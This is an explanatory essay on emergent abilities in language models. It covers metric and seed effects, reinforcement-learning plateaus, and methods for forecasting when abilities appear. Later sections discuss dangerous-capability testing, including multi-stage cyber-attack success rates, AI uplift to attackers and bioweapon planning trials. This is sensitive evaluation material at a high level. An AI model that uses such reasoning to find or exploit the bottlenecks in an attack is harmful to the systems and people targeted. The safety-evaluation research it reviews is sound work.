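When training runs succeed or fail by chance, steady progress can look like a jump. Suppose that successful runs score 90% and failed runs 5%, and that the chance of success rises with model size from 20% to 40%, 60% and 80%. The average score over many runs rises steadily, from 22% to 39%, 56% and 73%. But if someone trains only one model of each size, the most likely result is two scores of 5% followed by two of 90%, and the ability seems to appear suddenly between the second and third sizes.

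The researchers found a similar pattern on addition. The most common score jumped at a certain model size, while the share of runs scoring above 20% and the average score of those runs mostly rose gradually. On counting, they could pick out one seed whose scores jumped with size and another whose scores rose almost linearly, although the training data and settings were identical. Models of different sizes aren't alike just because they share a seed, so each of these curves is in effect a series of separate draws.

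Luck can also make progress look like decline. As the counting models got wider, their average score fell before it rose again. It fell because runs became less likely to succeed, even though the successful runs kept improving throughout.

The researchers then checked whether exact match had created the two groups. As a continuous counterpart, they took the loss on the worst token in each answer and averaged it over all the answers:

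$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{t}\ \text{loss}_{i,t}$$

where $\text{loss}_{i,t}$ is the loss on token $t$ of answer $i$. The two groups remained. The researchers also supplied the correct earlier tokens before measuring the loss on each one, so a single mistake couldn't set off others and open a gap between the groups.

This shows that a cutoff didn't create the split, but the metric is still harsh. The worst-token loss depends on only one token in each answer, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues' count of wrong tokens weights every token equally. The researchers chose it because errors were so rare that averaging over the whole answer would have hidden the failures. A defender of the scoring explanation could fairly reply that if failed runs got nearly every token right, they already had much of the ability. The failed runs on counting also formed a broader and less distinct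 group than those on addition.

That reply doesn't work for a third task, where the two groups had learned different rules. Small transformers had to turn English statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, so that "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A simpler but wrong rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first, which gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Every question in the training data fitted both rules. The test used sentences on which the rules differ, so a model would score 100% if it followed the correct rule and 0% if it followed the wrong one.

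With three layers, most models scored around 70% and applied neither rule consistently. With six layers, most of the 80 runs reached 100%, but some scored 0%. These two groups also remained separate when measured by loss. The low-scoring models were not close to succeeding, and making a model larger could move it from a middling score to either 100% or 0%.

Training a large language model 80 times would have been too expensive, so the researchers approximated it. They took finished Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the final attention layer and the output layer with random numbers, and trained the models further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most of the 80 versions of the smaller model scored near 0%. At 10%, they split into two groups, one near 0% and the other at 25% or above. Above 20%, all of them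 scored around 25% or higher. The larger model already reached that level at 10%.

The split also appeared in the loss on the MMLU answers. According to a statistical test, a single group of models would produce a split this clear less than once in 1,000 times. In some mixtures, this loss also showed separate groups among low-scoring models that had similar accuracy. The models' training loss, however, formed one smooth hump, so a developer who tracked only training loss would have had no sign that the runs had turned out so differently.

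However, the failed Qwen models may have kept their knowledge. They scored near 0% on four-option questions, far below the 25% expected from guessing, because they weren't giving valid answers. The jump was mainly in following the answer format, and a metric that compared only the probabilities of the four options might have shrunk or removed it. Format is a less convincing explanation for the improvement that began at a loss of 2.2, because the models in that experiment improved from the start on RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice layout.

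Replacing the top layers is also a weak substitute for training from scratch, because all the versions shared the same lower layers. Models trained from scratch could vary more or less than these did. The February 2026 version of the paper also gives two counts for the larger model, 80 versions in the main text and 20 in an appendix, so it is unclear how many there were.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* presents these findings as a correction to both sides, and I think the evidence from the small models supports that reading. Changing the metric didn't merge the groups, and a developer couldn't have used a smooth curve through earlier models to predict which group the next one would join. But an ability can become possible at a smaller size than the one where its score leaps, though believers in emergence often assume the two sizes are the same. On addition, the first successful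 runs appeared suddenly when models reached three layers, or two attention heads (units that work in parallel within a layer), but most runs didn't succeed until the models were larger. The smaller size does seem to be a real threshold, since one-layer models never managed the longer counting problems, however wide they were. A study with one run per size could easily miss this threshold.

### Long plateaus in reinforcement learning

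Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. GRPO, a widely used method, compares the scores of a group of attempts at the same task. If scoring is pass/fail and every attempt fails, the scores are all the same and the model learns nothing from them. Some researchers have concluded that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally.

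Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tested this with puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by their coloured tape. They invented a programming language for the factories, so no model could have seen the solutions in its training data. In one family of puzzles, the factory had to accept any robot whose tape contained a particular sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in this family, with 128 attempts at each. Those 12,800 failures would be unlikely if the average success probability were much above 0.02%.

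Training with a pass/fail reward made no progress, as expected. Sun and colleagues then gave each program partial credit for the share of test cases it handled correctly. The partial-credit score rose for about 100 training steps and levelled off, with fewer than one attempt in 10,000 fully correct. After this warm-up, they went back to the pass/fail reward. Fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded for about 450 more steps, and then the pass rate suddenly climbed to nearly 100%.

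A run of 1,000 steps took about three days, so the plateau lasted little more than a day. A tester who gave the model one attempt at each of the 100 puzzles during that time would probably have recorded at most one success. A few days later, the model would have solved nearly all of them in the same test.

This is a jump within a single training run. Sun and colleagues saw a similar plateau and sudden rise with a 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model and with another family of factory puzzles. It also happened when Qwen learned to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. Its pass rate on the training problems jumped to about 70% near step 200. Qwen could already solve some of the easier ball problems, so a jump doesn't have to start from zero. However, the settings they report use a single seed, and another seed might have moved or prevented the jump.

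A supporter of the scoring explanation would say the plateau wasn't flat. Each training step used 768 attempts, so even a success rate of 0.01% would have produced a full solution about every 13 steps. Every success makes similar attempts more likely, and the rate may have been multiplying steadily for some time. On a logarithmic axis the increase might look much steadier, and a tester who made thousands of attempts could perhaps have tracked it.

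This is a good argument for testing with more attempts, but it doesn't make the gain an illusion. Schaeffer and colleagues could remove a jump by rescoring old outputs because the scoring had no effect on what the models had learned. In reinforcement learning, the score is also the reward, so pass/fail scoring can change what the model learns. Qwen went from solving almost none of the puzzles to solving almost all of them, and rescoring its outputs would not change that.

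Partial credit gave some warning of the jump, since it rose before the model could reliably solve anything. But it levelled off hundreds of steps before the jump, so it didn't show when the jump would come. On a harder family of puzzles, partial credit also rose modestly and levelled off, but the pass rate stayed at zero. A tester who saw only the early partial-credit scores would have had trouble predicting which family the model would master.

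The model's earlier practice also mattered. In place of the partial-credit warm-up, Sun and colleagues tried training on basic puzzles and then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty. The model mastered the target family almost completely after practising puzzles about matching colour patterns, but stayed at a low pass rate after practising puzzles that treated the tape as a number. Two models that both fail a task may therefore differ greatly in how much they would gain from further training, depending on what else they have learned.

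### First successes on hard problems

Researchers also use the word "jump" for a much smaller change. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) study maths problems that a model fails on every attempt at one point in reinforcement learning and later solves at least once. They call this a zero-to-one jump in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* But one correct answer among many attempts is far from mastery, and it can happen without any sudden change in the success probability.

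For example, a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 47% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If a tester repeated the set of 64 attempts, the result would switch between "solved" and "unsolved" from one set to the next about half the time, even though the model hadn't changed.

Many problems switched between solved and unsolved, in both directions, when Zhu and colleagues replayed part of a model's training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 1,024 problems, then ran two replays from the same saved copy, changing only the random sampling of answers. With 64 attempts per problem, an average of 120 training problems became solved and 116 became unsolved in the first replay, compared with about 118 and 103 in the second. Some of the gains look real, because among the harder problems of a separate test called Math-Beyond, 12 became solved and about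 5 became unsolved in the first replay. Zhu and colleagues also report that when the model is about to solve a problem for the first time, its failed attempts tend to show more uncertainty near the start, which could make some first successes easier to anticipate.

Testing with more attempts also supports the metric view. On the 2024 problems from AIME, an American maths competition, standard reinforcement learning raised the model's average success rate on a single attempt from about 9% to 28%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 73% to 70%. The model had become more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, with no sign that it could solve more of them. On the 2025 problems, the share solved at least once rose from 40% to 47%, a difference of two problems out of 30.

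On the factory puzzles, the original Qwen model failed all 128 attempts at every problem, so its later success is much harder to explain as the model becoming more reliable at something it could already do.

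## The case that the pass/fail outcome is what matters

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could often turn software flaws into working attacks without human help. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a success rate near 0% in the company's internal tests. Some underlying skill may have improved smoothly between the two models. On a third view of sudden gains, this would matter little, because people who defend software would face working attacks that hadn't existed before.

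As applied to dangerous abilities, the argument has four premises:

1. People care about whether a task gets done, and a nearly finished task is worth little more than an unstarted one.
2. The chance of finishing a task can rise steeply while the skills behind it improve gradually.
3. Nobody has a smooth measure that shows in advance when the steep rise will come.
4. Harm follows the same pattern, so a model that fails a dangerous task adds little danger.

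Schaeffer and colleagues accept that gradual improvement can produce a steep rise, since that is their own explanation of emergence. They also never denied that the pass/fail score might matter more, according to an explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The US House Science Committee nevertheless wrote that their paper had "debunked" the work of Wei and colleagues. The disagreement is about the other three premises.

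### What 37 is worth when the answer is 38

In the blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei replied to critics of the paper in which he and his colleagues defined emergent abilities. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. Although 37 is closer than −2.591, Wei thinks giving it partial credit would be unhelpful and the amount would be arbitrary. He adds that researchers improve whatever a benchmark rewards, so the benchmark should reward the behaviour they want.

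That last point is weaker in safety testing, where nobody is trying to raise the score. A tester who wants a warning can use any measure that rises early enough, even one no user would care about. If the correct answer is 38, a model that answers 37 is no use to the person asking, but it is probably closer to getting the answer right than a model that answers −2.591. Wei accepts that a smooth "surrogate" measure would be very significant if it predicted the pass/fail score, but when he wrote the post, he had seen no substantial evidence that any could.

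Wei's argument holds even if the rise in scores is continuous, as long as it was unforeseen. Critics had pointed out that with enough model sizes the curve would surely be continuous, since one extra parameter among a million won't take a model from guessing to 90% accuracy. Wei calls this reasonable in theory, but a forecaster looking at flat scores from small models would still have no reason to expect the rise. He says researchers could predict GPT-4's loss on some tests from models with less than a thousandth of its compute, yet they can't predict some other abilities even from models with half the compute.

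### Whether anything smooth tracks the outcome

Wei suggested testing the surrogates by measuring loss and accuracy in small models, extrapolating the loss to a large model, and converting the predicted loss into an exact-match score. Researchers have since tried several related methods, and *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reviews some of them.

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) objects that substitute metrics "could not explain the sudden increase in target metrics" such as exact match. This is overstated, because smooth gains on each token can produce a steep rise in exact match. Hu and colleagues themselves use much the same formula as Schaeffer and colleagues to derive how success should grow with model size.

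A better reason to distrust substitutes for the pass/fail score is that per-token loss usually measures the probability a model gives to one reference answer, while many tasks have several correct answers. A model might nearly always write a working program while giving a tiny probability to the particular program in the answer key, so its loss on that program would poorly predict its chance of success. Hu and colleagues instead estimate the success probability directly, from very large numbers of attempts. They agree with Wei about which score matters but are more optimistic about predicting it.

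In a LessWrong discussion of the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues, one commenter quoted an imaginary conversation with a forecaster whose graph of average loss is a straight line. A questioner asks at what loss a model could hack into computers and which abilities will come next, but the forecaster can only offer to extend the line.

Another commenter replied that a well-designed hacking benchmark might scale predictably, and that few people had put much effort into building one. The commenter was far less worried by a sudden gain in hacking at a known amount of training compute than by one at an amount nobody could predict.

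Sudden gains are hard to predict beforehand. As others in the thread pointed out, anyone can straighten a rising curve afterwards by choosing a suitable scale, but that doesn't mean they could have predicted it. Computer scientist Tianshi Li raised a related objection in Quanta Magazine (2024), saying that the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show abrupt improvement, or when, so the abilities are "still unpredictable" in that sense.

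One reason to expect this problem to last, given in Windows on Theory, is that people often can't break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts until they have solved it. The objection is weaker for hazards that people already know how to cause. Security analysts, for example, have long divided intrusions into standard stages, and a tester can score each stage separately. The objection is stronger for new kinds of attack, or when a model takes a route no human attacker has used.

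Planning a biological attack is another hard case. CSET describes an experiment by RAND, a research organisation, in which groups of researchers spent hundreds of hours devising and scoring such plans, some with a language model's help. The results suggested that the models of the time weren't much use. It is far from obvious what smoothly changing measure would have predicted how capable a model must be to help significantly.

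### Harm from finished and unfinished attempts

An intrusion into a computer network is an example of all-or-nothing harm. An attacker who wants a company's customer records has to get in, find the right machine and copy the data out. An attacker who fails at any of these steps gets no records. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated attacks with many steps. If an attack has seven stages and the attacker has a 50% chance of completing each, the whole attack succeeds about 0.8% of the time.

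The best argument for taking the pass/fail outcome seriously is that, in an intrusion, the target's defences determine how good the attack must be, whether or not anyone runs a test. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes how a benchmark's cutoff can make smooth progress look sudden. In those cases, the tester could usually have chosen a different cutoff.

But defences vary, so as models improve, the number of targets they can break into may rise more gradually than their success against any one target. Attackers can also try many times. At a success rate of 0.8%, 1,000 independent attempts would produce about eight successful intrusions, yet the same model would score zero on a 13-item test about nine times in ten. Total harm can therefore rise gradually even if the harm from each attempt is all-or-nothing. This is less reassuring for rare, catastrophic attacks, because although their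 expected harm also rises with the chance of success, there may be no smaller harms to warn people first.

All-or-nothing scoring is a worse fit when the model is helping a person. Suppose someone has a 60% chance of completing each stage of a seven-stage attack, and so a 2.8% chance of completing the whole attack. If a model's advice raises the chance at each stage to 70%, the overall chance rises to 8.2%, almost three times as high. The model might do this by answering questions and finding mistakes, yet score zero on a test that required it to carry out the whole attack alone.

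Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that existing tests largely miss attackers' use of chatbots for ordinary technical questions and help with debugging. Many of these tests focus on what a model can do autonomously.

### When someone else supplies the missing step

The strongest objection to the pass/fail view is that it ignores partial progress that could be useful to an attacker. Suppose a model completes six of an attack's seven stages and fails the item. A person with the right skill, or an existing piece of software, might be able to do the seventh, yet the model would get the same score as one that achieved nothing.

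In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) think the main risk is that AI will drastically reduce the time, money or expertise needed for stages of an attack that used to take a lot of them. Finding a previously unknown software flaw can take an expert months, so a model that did only part of that work could still be valuable to an attacker who could do the rest.

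A defender of pass/fail scoring can reply that the missing step may be the one people also find hardest. Rodriguez and colleagues call such a stage a bottleneck. A person with a 95% chance at each of six stages but only a 1% chance at the seventh would have about a 0.7% chance of succeeding overall. A model that made the six easier stages certain would raise that to just 1%. A model that helped only with the hard stage, increasing the chance there to 50%, would raise the overall chance to 37%.

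In this example, a model could complete six-sevenths of the task and add almost no danger. Something similar may be true of software attacks. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) found that every model they tested could trigger the flaws it was given, but almost none except Mythos Preview could take full control of the target program. They warn that triggering a flaw doesn't show that an attacker could use it to cause harm.

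The reply works only when models and people fail at the same step, and often they don't. Sinha and colleagues found that models answering without reasoning first soon lost track of a running total, which a patient person with a calculator could have kept. A person can easily make up for a failure like this, so a score of zero leaves out most of the danger. The bottleneck also depends on the attacker. A specialist may already be able to do the stage that stops a beginner, and may only lack time for the others.

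Rodriguez and colleagues looked for bottlenecks in records of past attacks and asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each stage. They acknowledge that such estimates are subjective and depend on context. Even so, a tester who knows which stage a model failed can at least ask whether an attacker could get past it some other way. A single pass/fail mark for the whole item doesn't identify the failed stage.

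### From a test result to harm

A pass can be misleading too. Language models can write convincing scam emails, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda report that the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. An industry group saw attacks rise gradually until March 2023 and then drop suddenly, which it attributed to the closure of a free provider of web domains. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what limited phishing, although they allow that criminals may just have been slow to adopt the tools. These figures mostly cover the first year or so after ChatGPT's release, so they are weak evidence of how attackers use current models.

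Developers often publish test results without connecting them to harm. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) cites OpenAI's safety document for its o1 model, which contains many measurements of biological capability but no explanation of what they mean for real-world risk.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to make that connection for nine kinds of cyber attack. In simplified form, they estimate

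$$\text{yearly damage} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}$$

For one kind of attack, nine security experts estimated how AI would change these quantities, given the difficulty of the benchmark tasks it could complete. Language models simulating experts produced estimates on a larger scale. AI could increase any of the four quantities, and no single one accounted for most of the added risk across all the scenarios. A test of whether a model can complete an attack is most informative about the chance of success, so it may miss the risk from a model that mainly lets attackers make more attempts.

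In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated damage was already higher with the AI systems of the time than without them, and higher still with a system that could reliably do every benchmark task. If these estimates are right, some harm comes well before a system gets a perfect score. But they are judgements that nobody has checked against actual attacks. The experts' estimates also varied more as the benchmark tasks got harder, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

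To support the pass/fail view, researchers would need to show that a model that fails the test gives people little help in causing harm, while one that passes gives much more. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a suitable method, the human uplift trial, which measures how well people can do a difficult or dangerous task with an AI system's help. An ideal trial would randomly assign people with similar skills to work with no model, a model that fails the test, or a model that passes it. It would need to include both specialists and beginners, who may get stuck at different stages.

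*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that compared beginners with and without access to language models. Access made no significant difference to how many people completed the main sequence of laboratory tasks, but on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, more people succeeded in the group with access. Hong and colleagues suggest that people who get further may be more likely to finish eventually. Only nine of the 153 participants completed the sequence, which is too few to tell whether this is true.

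## Whether smooth measures predict pass/fail scores

If all-or-nothing scoring turns steady progress into a jump, a forecaster with a smooth measure should be able to predict when the jump will come. Wei suggested testing this by using small models to predict a larger model's result on the smooth measure, then converting that prediction into a pass/fail score. Scaling laws make the first step fairly reliable when the smooth measure is average loss on general text, but the second step has turned out to be much harder.

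### From log-likelihood to accuracy

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for the point at which the conversion goes wrong. The team included all three authors of the 2023 paper that attributed sudden gains to scoring. They ran five families of language models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and calculated each question's score in stages:

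1. Take the log-likelihood of the correct answer, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to that answer out of everything it could write next. With the sign reversed, this is the loss on the answer.
2. Undo the logarithm to get the probability itself.
3. Divide by the total probability of the listed options, which gives the correct answer's share:

$$\text{share} = \frac{p(\text{correct answer})}{\sum_i p(\text{option}_i)}$$

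4. Give a mark of 1 if the correct answer has the largest share and 0 otherwise. The average of these marks is the model's accuracy.

At each stage, the team calculated the rank correlation between a question's score and training compute across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-likelihood. Undoing the logarithm made no difference, because it leaves the models in the same order. The figure fell to about 40% when the team compared the correct answer's probability with those of the other options. Marking each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

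Much of the damage therefore happens before anyone applies a pass/fail mark. An invented question with two options shows how:

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Loss on the correct answer | 2.30 | 1.20 | 1.05 |
| Probability of the wrong option | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Correct answer's share | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
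| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.43 |
| Mark | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The medium model assigns the correct answer three times the probability that the small model does, and its loss is almost half as large. But the wrong option's probability has also tripled, so the medium model still answers incorrectly. The large model assigns the correct answer only slightly more probability than the medium model does, but it gets the question right because the wrong option's probability has halved. A forecaster using only the loss on the correct answer would have expected the score to jump at the medium model instead of the large one.

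In the real data, the probabilities of right and wrong options also tended to rise together as compute grew. This may be because a model learns what kind of answer a question calls for before it learns which answer is right. But the relationship was too loose to be much help, because among questions where the correct answer had the same probability, the probability of the wrong options could differ by several orders of magnitude.

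In the table, the Brier score changes only when the correct answer's share does, since it is calculated from the shares. Schaeffer and colleagues found much the same on the benchmarks, where replacing the shares with Brier scores did not restore the lost correlation with compute. This qualifies the 2023 argument that jumps disappear under the Brier score and that forecasters should choose continuous metrics, because a Brier curve can rise without a jump and still be hard to predict.

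The 2024 paper argues that averaging over many questions doesn't cancel out the fluctuations, because moving probability from one wrong option to another affects the mark only if one of them is a close rival to the correct answer. That explains why an average could be hard to predict, but the researchers never tried to forecast one. They measured correlations on single questions, and an average over a thousand questions may be much steadier than the result on any one of them.

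Some of the correlations between compute and right-or-wrong marks are also weak simply because the marks have only two values. If the 10% of models with the most compute get a question right and all the others get it wrong, compute perfectly separates the two groups, but the rank correlation is only about 0.52. The fall from 90% to 40% is better evidence because the shares are continuous, so this problem doesn't affect them.

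### How often scores follow the loss

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how common predictable scores are. They went back to published results on 46 tasks from a study that had trained models of many sizes on several collections of text. In the best case, a simple curve links a model's score $y$ to its loss $x$ on a fixed sample of text:

$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b$$

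A forecaster can estimate $a$, $b$ and $c$ from small models and use them to predict a larger model's score. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On some of the others, scores got worse as loss improved, or changed direction partway. Some improved too erratically to extrapolate, and some showed no trend. The remaining tasks had an S-shaped curve, which Lourie and colleagues call breakthrough scaling.

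Only the S-shaped curves look like sudden gains, so these results don't mean that 61% of tasks have emergent abilities. Some of the tasks with no trend may have been too hard for the models. Still, extrapolating the simple curve would give wrong forecasts for all 28 tasks.

The results also depended on the experiment. Of the ten tasks that appeared in both the original study and a second one, three showed different trends. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, changed direction in the first study but followed a clean curve in the second, which used more answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second study showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. MMLU scores rose in both studies, but the curves differed in shape and noise.

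The choice of text for measuring loss can change a forecast. Models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, followed the same curve of score against loss on one reading test when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured loss on computer code instead, the models trained on C4 seemed to do much better at the same loss. On another test, switching from C4 to code reversed which models looked better. There is no obvious rule for which text to use, and a forecaster who tries several can find one that fits past results.

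Poor tuning may explain some earlier failures to extrapolate from small models, and better experiments may fix this. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with as few as 4 million parameters and varied their hyperparameters, the settings, such as learning rate, that developers choose before training. They couldn't estimate a reliable scaling law with 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size. They could see a scaling law with 64 combinations, and their estimate of it was accurate with 256.

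But that scaling law only predicts loss, which is the easier of the forecaster's two steps. To get from loss to ability, the 2026 paper relies on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when they reach the same loss, "even when those capabilities are hard to know in advance". A developer who has seen one model succeed can therefore predict that another will succeed at the same loss. Like the Zhipu and Tsinghua team's turning point, this evidence can't show where an ability will first appear if no model has reached that point.

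Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, suspected that average loss leaves out too much information. They built a small neural network that forecasts a model's accuracy from its scores in the first fifth of a training run and the probabilities it gives to 256,000 individual pieces of general text. Across 66 tasks, the network's forecasts were off by 1.99 percentage points on average. S-shaped curves fitted to average loss were off by 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave those curves the true later loss.

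They also trained one version of the network on averaged probabilities and another on past scores alone. The version with the averages did worse on eight of the ten benchmarks that they report separately, so in these experiments the smoothest measure usually gave no improvement over past scores alone. But past scores are least useful when every earlier model has scored zero. An average error across 66 tasks also doesn't show how well the method would predict the end of a long flat stretch.

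### Moving the onset to weaker models

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tackled the harder problem of predicting the point at which scores start to rise, using only models that score at or near chance. Finetuning means training a model further on examples of a particular task. They finetuned copies saved at different points in the training of OpenLLaMA, an open family of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The finetuned copies also scored near chance before they began to improve, but the improvement started at a higher loss, and therefore in weaker models. The more finetuning examples the researchers used, the weaker the models that showed it.

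They describe this pattern with a line that is flat and then bends upwards:

$$\text{score} = A\,\max\left(E(D) - L,\ 0\right) + B$$

$L$ is the loss from the model's original training, $B$ is the floor and $A$ is the slope after the onset. $E(D)$ is the loss at which the onset occurs after finetuning on $D$ examples, and it follows

$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

The researchers finetune weak models on different numbers of examples and estimate the constants from the results. They then set $D$ to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt to find the loss at which a model should begin to succeed without finetuning.

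They made their forecasts from copies of the 3-billion-parameter model and checked them against the two larger ones. The four tests were MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA. In CoLA, models judge whether sentences are grammatical. All four forecasts met the standard for success, which was to come within 0.1 of the true onset, measured in loss. The researchers then removed the copies with the most training to find out how early they could have made the forecasts.

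| Test | Furthest successful forecast, in compute | Error using all copies | Error without the three most-trained copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times ahead | 0.041 | 0.664 |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times ahead | 0.022 | 0.110 |
| CoLA | 2.3 times ahead | 0.064 | 2.217 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times ahead | 0.003 | 0.616 |

On CommonsenseQA, removing just the most-trained copy increased the error from 0.003 to 0.985. The method also gives a range of uncertainty, but that range did not reliably warn of large errors. For MMLU without the last three copies, the method put about 95% of its probability on values at least 0.5 away from the true onset.

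Even the successful forecasts extended only to modest increases in compute. A fourfold increase would not have been enough to get from GPT-3's second-largest version to its largest. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI's much longer-range forecasts for GPT-4 covered only abilities already improving in smaller models.

The researchers also made the four forecasts when the larger models already existed, and they compared several formulas on the same tests before recommending one. The formula also assumes that an onset will come, so it can't easily predict that a model family will never master a task.

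They made one forecast about a model that didn't exist. On APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, the three LLaMA 2 models solved between 0.04% and 0.16% of them. The method predicted an onset at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of roughly 250 billion to 500 billion. Nobody could check this, because the largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion. But the forecast does show how lenient the standard for success was. The loss at the predicted onset was only 0.15 lower than the 70-billion-parameter model's, so at that scale a forecast could miss by 0.1 and be wrong about the necessary size by a factor of two or three.

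These experiments support parts of two rival views. MMLU and CommonsenseQA still showed an onset when the researchers used a continuous metric, which counts against the idea that scoring creates every onset. But weak models that scored equally badly responded to finetuning in an orderly way, so there were differences between them that their scores didn't reflect. The researchers don't know whether finetuning speeds up a real change inside the model or brings out an ability that was already there.

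### Forecasting the performance of coding agents

Many hazardous-capability tests use agents, models that work through a task over many steps with tools such as a command line. Snell and colleagues warn that finetuning may be less effective for agents because they have to combine many skills. Software engineering is a harmless setting with the same forecasting problem.

A base model has learned from large amounts of text but hasn't had post-training, the later training that teaches it to follow instructions and use tools. Base models score close to zero on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix faults in real software, largely because they can't operate the tools. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) wanted to know which base models would become good coding agents after post-training.

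The researchers began with successful attempts by stronger models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. They replayed each attempt and ran the task's tests after every change to the code. They treated the first change that made the tests pass as the decisive step. They then gave each base model a record of everything before that step and measured the probability it gave to the successful action. They also tested whether it could pick that action from four options and whether it could write a working solution of its own in a limited number of tries.

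Each measure ranked ten base models in nearly the same order as their post-trained versions ranked on SWE-bench Verified. When the recorded attempts came from a different benchmark, the rank correlations were between 0.87 and 0.96. HumanEval, a popular set of short programming exercises, had a correlation of −0.39, so the base models that did best on it tended, if anything, to become worse agents. A smooth measure can evidently be informative about a long task if it measures the right step.

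The probability of the successful action had a correlation of 0.96. The correlation fell to 0.67 when the researchers tested whether the model gave that action a higher probability than three failed ones. This fits the 2024 finding on multiple-choice questions, where comparing the correct answer with wrong ones also weakened a good signal. Presenting all four actions together and asking the model to choose worked better.

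But ranking ten models is easier than forecasting when the next one will succeed. Yu and colleagues predicted the order of models whose post-trained versions already existed, and we can't tell from the order whether the best of them will score 5% or 70%. Scores can also differ widely between closely related tests. The post-trained version of one model, Gemma 4 26B, scored 52.0% on SWE-bench Verified but 17.3% on a version covering more programming languages. The method also needs a record of someone succeeding at the task. A human expert could supply one for a known type of cyber attack, but no such record may exist for a new type.

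Early signs from within an attempt may be less useful. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) tested whether the first 20,000 tokens of a coding agent's work could distinguish attempts that later succeeded from failed attempts at the same task. Two kinds of predictor did about as well as chance on both easy and hard tasks. Because the paper compared attempts at the same task, it doesn't show whether early progress, averaged over many attempts, could distinguish a stronger model from a weaker one.

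### What would count as a successful forecast

A forecaster would face some of these problems with hazardous tasks too. In a hacking challenge, the agent chooses between useful and useless commands at every step, though there is no list of wrong options. It can give the useful command a higher probability than an earlier model did and still give a useless one an even higher probability.

Finetuning also has practical drawbacks. A developer would need worked examples of dangerous tasks, and the finetuned model might itself be dangerous. Outside testers who can only send prompts to a model couldn't use the method. Snell and colleagues found that changing the number of examples in the prompt didn't move the onset, but even a very limited update to the model's parameters did.

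Successive releases also differ in their training data, which breaks the main condition for using loss as a guide. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, came closer to a tester's situation by fitting curves to one period's models and checking them on the next period's. Each curve estimated the score that only the top 2% of models would exceed at a given amount of compute. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve was within about two percentage points of the intended 98%. On hard maths problems, newer models kept beating the curve, as one would expect if training methods had improved. Zhang and colleagues checked the curves only within the range of compute that the earlier models covered, so they tested whether the curves hold over time but did not extrapolate to larger models.

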